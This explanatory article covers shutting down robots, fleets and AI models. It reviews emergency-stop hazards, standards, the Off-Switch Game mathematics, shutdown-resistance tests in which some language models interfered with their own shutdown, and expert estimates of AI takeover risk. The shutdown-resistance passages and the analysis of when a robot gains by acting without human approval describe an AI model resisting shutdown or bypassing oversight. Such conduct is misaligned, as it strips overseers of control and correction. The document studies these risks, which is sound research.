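Switching off a robot can mean stopping one body, a whole fleet or the AI model behind them. A button on a robot's back can cut power to its motors, though stopping even one body is harder than it sounds. Stopping a fleet takes a command that reaches every robot in it. The model may run in a distant data centre, and copies may exist on computers that neither the owner nor the maker controls.

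### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

An emergency stop on a robot arm bolted to a factory floor locks the arm's joints with brakes, so it stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a safety engineer warns in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that one of them "can fall over and crush you". An 80-kilogram robot whose weight is centred 0.9 metres above the floor could hit the ground with roughly the energy of a bowling ball dropped from ten metres. Makers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

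An emergency stop can be a controlled stop, in which the machine moves to a safe position before its motors lose power. A humanoid could crouch or sit down. But it needs working software, sensors and joints to do that, and a fault in one of them may be the reason someone pressed the button.

In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt, the technology chief of Universal Robots, points out that a software error can topple a humanoid just as a power failure can. His company's robot arms compete with humanoids for factory work. He adds that, depending on the workplace, a robot may have to meet the highest reliability level in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls. That level allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours (about 1,100 years) of continuous running.

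Makers are trying several ways to reduce the danger from falling robots. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. That should protect a person standing next to it, though not a patient it is carrying. Dexmate puts its robots' arms on a wheeled base, with the heavy battery at the bottom, so that they don't fall. Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory.

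A robot can also do harm by stopping at the wrong moment, for example while holding a pan of boiling water over a stove. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore recommends that engineers decide in advance how a robot should end each action when it loses permission to continue. They can then test the robot by withdrawing permission at random moments and checking whether it follows the plan.

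### The rules for robots that balance

Existing safety standards don't fully cover humanoid robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It has reached the committee draft stage. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Work formally began in May 2025, and publication is due around May 2028.

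The new standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes or military robots. Makers of home robots can use the existing standard for service robots, but *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

Standards are voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding from January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It also requires that a power failure not lead to a dangerous situation. An emergency stop that made a heavy humanoid fall on someone nearby would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

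DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard, which could eventually give makers a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. But the law takes effect about 16 months before the standard is due, so until the standard arrives, makers will have to show by other means that their robots stop safely.

### The robot that staff had to pin down

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid reportedly lost its remote-control connection during a demonstration. It fell on its back and kept thrashing its arms and legs while engineers struggled to restrain it, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). A column in Mint (2026) says the engineers had to pin the robot down to switch it off. It isn't clear whether the robot lacked an emergency stop or the engineers couldn't reach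 one.

Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the robot's movements to a technical malfunction, so the robot was probably not resisting anyone. Other humanoids crashed into barriers or broke at the waist during preparations for robotics events in Beijing that month, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

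The robot was already on the floor, so cutting the power could no longer make it fall. It would have stopped by itself if its maker had designed it to cut power to its motors after a fall and a lost signal. The draft ISO standard might not have required this, since the robot was at a public exhibition. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control.

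The Mint column calls for a hardware switch that cuts the power to the robot's movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. No change to the AI's software could disable it. But someone would still have to reach the switch, and a humanoid can walk away or push a hand aside. A separate radio receiver wired to the motors would let people press the switch from a distance, as long as nobody jammed the signal.

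### Stopping the fleet and the model

If a stop command reaches 99.9% of a fleet of 10,000 robots, ten keep moving. If the emergency is a fault in the robots' shared software, the same fault may also have broken their connection, and the command may reach far fewer of them.

A safer design lets each robot work only while it keeps receiving permission. But then a network failure, or an attacker with a radio jammer, could halt the whole fleet. Every robot would need to be able to put down its load and get into a safe position without help.

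Switching off all the robots would leave the model intact. If the planner runs in a data centre, shutting down the data centre stops the planning, but smaller models on the robots may keep them moving for a while. If the whole model runs on board, every robot contains a copy. And if the developer has published the weights, nobody knows where all the copies are.

To stop a model everywhere, governments would therefore need to find the computers running it and have the power to shut them down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses such an "Off Switch", but says plans for one don't yet have a concrete goal. Open questions include who should control it, when to use it, and how widely AI can spread before the switch becomes unworkable. A first version might cover only the United States, so it wouldn't stop copies running abroad.

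### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if the machines don't prevent it. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps a robot achieve its other goals, so a robot told to fetch coffee might protect its off switch in order to finish the task.

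*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

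Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Its options are worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Deferring to a human who always judges correctly:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring to the human is best for the robot because the human would stop it only when its action is harmful. The robot would have no such reason to stay exposed to a lightning strike, which is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

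Real people make mistakes. If the human misjudges good and bad actions alike at rate *e*, she approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring to her is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*. Once *e* exceeds one third, this is less than the 4 the robot can expect from acting without permission.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

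| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by letting a human decide whether to switch it off, even if the human's judgment is perfect, and it does worse if the human makes any mistakes. Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would also ignore a competent adult.

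The flat error rate may make people look less reliable than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer to them. They also warn that making a robot as uncertain as possible won't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants isn't much use.

### Objections to the model

The most serious objection seems to be that the model assumes the robot wants what is best for the human. A robot that had learned a different goal in training could be very unsure what its owner wanted and still have no reason to care, and being switched off would keep it from pursuing its own goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms, in a version of the model with more realistic human errors, that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave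 its off switch alone, but this doesn't mean that uncertainty is sufficient.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that if the robot can find out what the human wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

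In the model, the robot also loses no points by asking. In the example, the robot with 80% confidence would give up as many as 4 points to consult a perfect judge, but the one with 99% confidence would give up only 0.2. A humanoid that makes thousands of movements a day can't ask about each one.

The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code written for 1.0 is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code written for 2.0 is worth +5 on 2.0 but −5 on 1.0, which it crashes.

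If the AI always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the AI runs old code without asking, even though they share exactly the same goals and she reasons perfectly. If the AI could tell her everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the AI defer less often than no communication.

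Other researchers have looked for designs that don't depend on uncertainty. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to make someone press it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he has since proposed agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, and so wouldn't give up anything to stay on.

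A blunter approach is to make obeying a shutdown infinitely more important than any task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this works only if the agent's surroundings can tolerate the shutdown, which may not be true for a humanoid that falls when switched off. Developers could also reward deference in training, but they can correct only the resistance they notice.

It may also be unwise for a robot to obey every request to shut down. A burglar, for instance, would want to switch off a security robot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires only that agents accept shutdown in specified circumstances. Someone has to specify those circumstances, and the robot has to recognise them correctly.

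### What shutdown tests show

In tests, some AI models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, according to *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (Palisade Research) reports that a model running a robot dog sometimes did so too. Researchers disagree about whether unclear instructions explain this behavior.

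Google DeepMind's researchers argued that a model may interfere with a shutdown because its instructions don't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown comes first. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication that supports this explanation. OpenAI's o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, although its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown even if the task was incomplete. When new instructions made clear that shutdown had priority over everything else, it didn't interfere in any of another 100 runs.

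Schlatter and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The wording mattered a great deal, but some models still interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user says anything. A robot maker would naturally put its safety rules there. In simulated trials of the robot dog, explicit instructions made interference less common but didn't end it.

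Both sides could be right about different models and wordings. The replication tested only one model, and zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Schlatter and colleagues' trials included Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

Even if unclear instructions explain every case, the problem will remain outside the laboratory. A nurse who tells a robot to keep going until every resident has had their pills probably won't add that an emergency stop takes priority. The maker has to build in that priority so that it holds however the owner phrases a request.

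Newer tests may give a better idea of how models behave in ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) warns that a model might pass a fixed shutdown test because the scenario has leaked into its training data. Its method is to insert shutdown requests at different points in existing tasks, including recordings of developers' real work with AI. This timing is relevant to robots because people are most likely to need the off switch when a robot is halfway through a job.

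## What experts think of the takeover risk

In the large surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The questions don't mention humanoid robots or a takeover, and such a disaster could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist used AI to design a virus. The typical estimate is between 2% and 10%, but some well-known researchers give 50% or more, and others think the danger is close to zero.

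### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian-language report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after discarding those from people it had invited by mistake.

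*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints the main question, which was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10%. The mean was 18% because a minority gave very high figures, and about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

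*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the 2023 round. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose only from 16% to 18%. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a few of them move from 5% to 10%. In the latest round, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording.

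In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, twice as high as for AI advances in general. The two estimates can't both be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

These researchers worry more about other risks than about takeover. When AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying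 about deepfakes.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 questions and the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. The 3% figure partly supports the complaint about framing, because few researchers seem to raise the subject unprompted. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that critics have misunderstood its methods and underrate how robust they are. But nine in ten people invited to the latest round didn't respond, and their views are unknown. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

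AI Impacts' 2024 answers also predate every AI incident of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of researchers wanted to slow or stop that development, but he may be describing the same poll. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred a slower pace and 34% a faster one. Because the newer poll is so small, it is hard to tell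 whether opinion has changed.

A chatbot will probably answer 10% too. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers in 2023. The models' agreement adds little evidence for that figure, because many of them learned from similar text, which may well include the surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

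### Why superforecasters and AI specialists differ

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting competitions. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
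|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The first two rows come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, and the others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks, so experts answering that question were also imagining very good robots.

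The two groups were further apart in the institute's 2022 tournament, where the AI specialists gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 2.1%. Some of this gap reflects who took part. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people often become specialists in AI risk because they are already worried about it. The experts on the broader 2026 panel, which includes economists and industry leaders, give 5%, while the superforecasters' figure has hardly changed.

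The groups also reason differently. Superforecasters usually start from how often something similar has happened, and almost nothing has ever killed a tenth of humanity in five years. This method works well for elections and wars but may fail for a technology without close precedents. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. But nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI will turn on people, which is a different skill from predicting test scores a few years ahead.

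In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that after weeks of discussion, the concerned group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

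Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI was about 90% likely to become powerful by 2100. The sceptics differed mainly in expecting harm to take longer and people to respond. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included less severe disasters, such as a large fall in population, the gap was much smaller, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

A century without an existential catastrophe from AI would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. They gave a 99.88% chance of avoiding one this century and the concerned group gave 80%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1 (99.88 ÷ 80). Forecasts of earlier events, such as whether AI systems learn to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, are much more useful for comparing the two views.

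### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

These figures differ partly because they come from questions about different events. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explains that the 2022 tournament asked separately about extinction and catastrophe. The specialists gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI but only a 3% chance of extinction.

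A takeover is a third event, and these questions fit it badly:

| What happens | Human extinction? | Over 10% of people killed? | Extinction or permanent disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI rules permanently but keeps people alive to do physical work | No | No | Yes |
| A terrorist's AI-designed virus kills a fifth of humanity | No | Yes | Probably not |
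| A dictator uses loyal robots to rule the world for good | No | No | Unclear, since one person still has power |

AI Impacts' wording comes closest to describing a takeover because it includes disempowerment, but it combines that with extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% is for each. Carlsmith's estimate of at least 5% by 2070 was explicitly about AI that seeks power, but it came from one person. The surveys cover large groups, but their questions are less specific.

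*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They thought 18 of these each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. Such high estimates are easier to reach because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and the list included environmental harm and unemployment. When the experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first and the concentration of power second, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Both concerns are closer to misuse than to machines taking over.

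The wording of a question can affect people's estimates even more than the event they are asked about. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another. People who rarely think about small probabilities may have no fixed figure in mind until someone asks.

### A date is not a danger

An early forecast for human-level AI doesn't imply a high risk of disaster, though news reports often present the two together. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The 2016 survey put that date at 2061. But when researchers in the latest survey were asked for the date when machines could take over every *occupation*, their answer was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap makes little sense,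 and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. Quoting only one of the two dates makes researchers sound much more certain than they are.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel think there is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it could qualify even if humanoid robots could still hardly walk. Cybernews used a looser definition, a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22% of its respondents said that AGI already existed.

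*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for the arrival of AGI. Earlier arrival probably increases the danger, since it leaves less time to prepare. But the 2023 sceptics thought powerful AI was almost certain by 2100 and still put the chance of a catastrophe at little more than one in a thousand.

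The panel's own reports have also caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists some questions about what *other* panellists would think, but its first report presented the answers as probabilities. The institute later reworded the report, as noted in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### The reasons that individual researchers give

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow a neural network through training rather than design it, so they can't inspect its plans. They also think a system won't end up pursuing the goals developers train into it. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on the risk because he thinks superhuman AI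 built with present methods would kill everyone.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, is less certain. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times Australia. But he said nobody knows how to estimate the risk, because people have never made anything that might soon be more intelligent than they are. He named persuasion, biological and computer viruses, and cyberattacks as ways an AI could cause this, none of which requires a robot.

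Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, worries most about systems that act rather than only answer questions. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models which could evade human control were "on the horizon". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that it is a mistake to give a powerful machine any fixed objective, because it will pursue that objective even where its makers forgot to mention something they cared about. He wants machines that remain unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper he co-wrote, analyses this design.

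People inside the AI companies have recently given some of the highest figures. They started speaking out after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade.
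- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams may be no more pessimistic than Irving, because his overall estimate could be far lower than 70% if he thinks regulation is likely and would work. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, gave no percentage but said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

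Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include an AI takeover, but also a dictatorship or a war, so the figure isn't an estimate of extinction risk. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, describes a slower danger in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He says people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI and hand over more power as it automates more of the economy.

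Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He argued in 2024 that the most intelligent people are rarely the most eager to rule, and that engineers can build AI with objectives that keep it obedient. His point about dominance doesn't fully answer Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on AI wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares his doubts about language models, which he considers unreliable at reasoning. Marcus still favours strict regulation, because an unreliable system can do great damage if people trust it.

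Few of these people talk about robots. Flemming Splidsboel, who follows the war in Ukraine at the Danish research institute DIIS, did answer a question about armed humanoids run by AI. A Ukrainian weapons developer had told the newspaper B.T. that he expects remote-controlled humanoids at the front in five years and AI-controlled ones perhaps five years after that. Andersen (2026) reports in *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden* that Splidsboel called robots turning on people a nightmare scenario but wasn't very worried about it. He thinks the robots might kill civilians by mistake, and he is more concerned that armies will use AI to make decisions and a simple situation will escalate too quickly. He is an expert on war rather than AI, so his view is more useful for understanding how armies behave than what a superintelligence could do. Brooks, who builds robots, has focused on their weak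 hands and the danger of standing next to one that falls.

### What researchers have signed together

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and leaders of the main AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it, which probably helped to attract so many names.

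A statement from October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed it. The statement makes no exception for a company that believes its own methods are safe, so a developer could hardly sign it and continue as before.

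When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman agreed. Irving doesn't think this is enough. He says the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's cooperation and could simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

### Expertise, selection and money

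A takeover would involve coups, power stations and the behavior of governments under pressure, and knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on any of these. Researchers at AI companies have probably seen more of what unreleased models can do than anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them about AI's capabilities. Outsiders may be better judges of whether a hacked power company would recover in a day or a month.

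The most alarming estimates also come from people selected, or self-selected, in ways that favour alarm. Palisade Research, which tests AI models and campaigns on AI risk, interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The interviews can't show how many of his colleagues share his reasons, though those reasons may be good.

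Critics often suspect that companies advertise danger to make their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt" and said that executives sounded calmer in public than in private. His resignation makes the marketing explanation less likely in his case. A slower pace for everyone might suit a company that is already ahead, so Amodei could have a commercial interest in calling for one even if he is sincere.

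People outside the companies also have interests. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and run an institute whose donors share their fears. LeCun has founded a company to build a different kind of AI, and it would benefit if investors lost faith in language models. These interests favor different conclusions, so they can't explain the whole debate, and an argument isn't wrong just because someone profits from it. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight.

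### What the disagreement turns on

Expectations about how fast AI will improve explain part of the difference. If the institute's slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, with risks of 2% and 10%, an overall risk of 5% by 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress (0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%). This is a rough estimate, since medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. But even an expert who became certain of rapid progress would typically raise their estimate to only about 10%. Irving's 50%, which is for the much worse event of extinction, must rest on something else as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

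Experts also disagree about whether smaller disasters would come first and make governments act. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but only a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though only after their release. This would do little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system that hides its aims may give no useful warning.

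LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether developers can give a highly capable system goals that keep it under control, and the 2026 incidents haven't settled the question.

Robots matter mainly to people who think an AI couldn't keep power without replacing human workers. Lee, who expects replacing them to take decades, would have reason to raise his estimate of the danger if cheap, reliable humanoids filled factories by 2030. Hinton would have little reason to change his estimate, because the viruses and cyberattacks he fears don't depend on robots.
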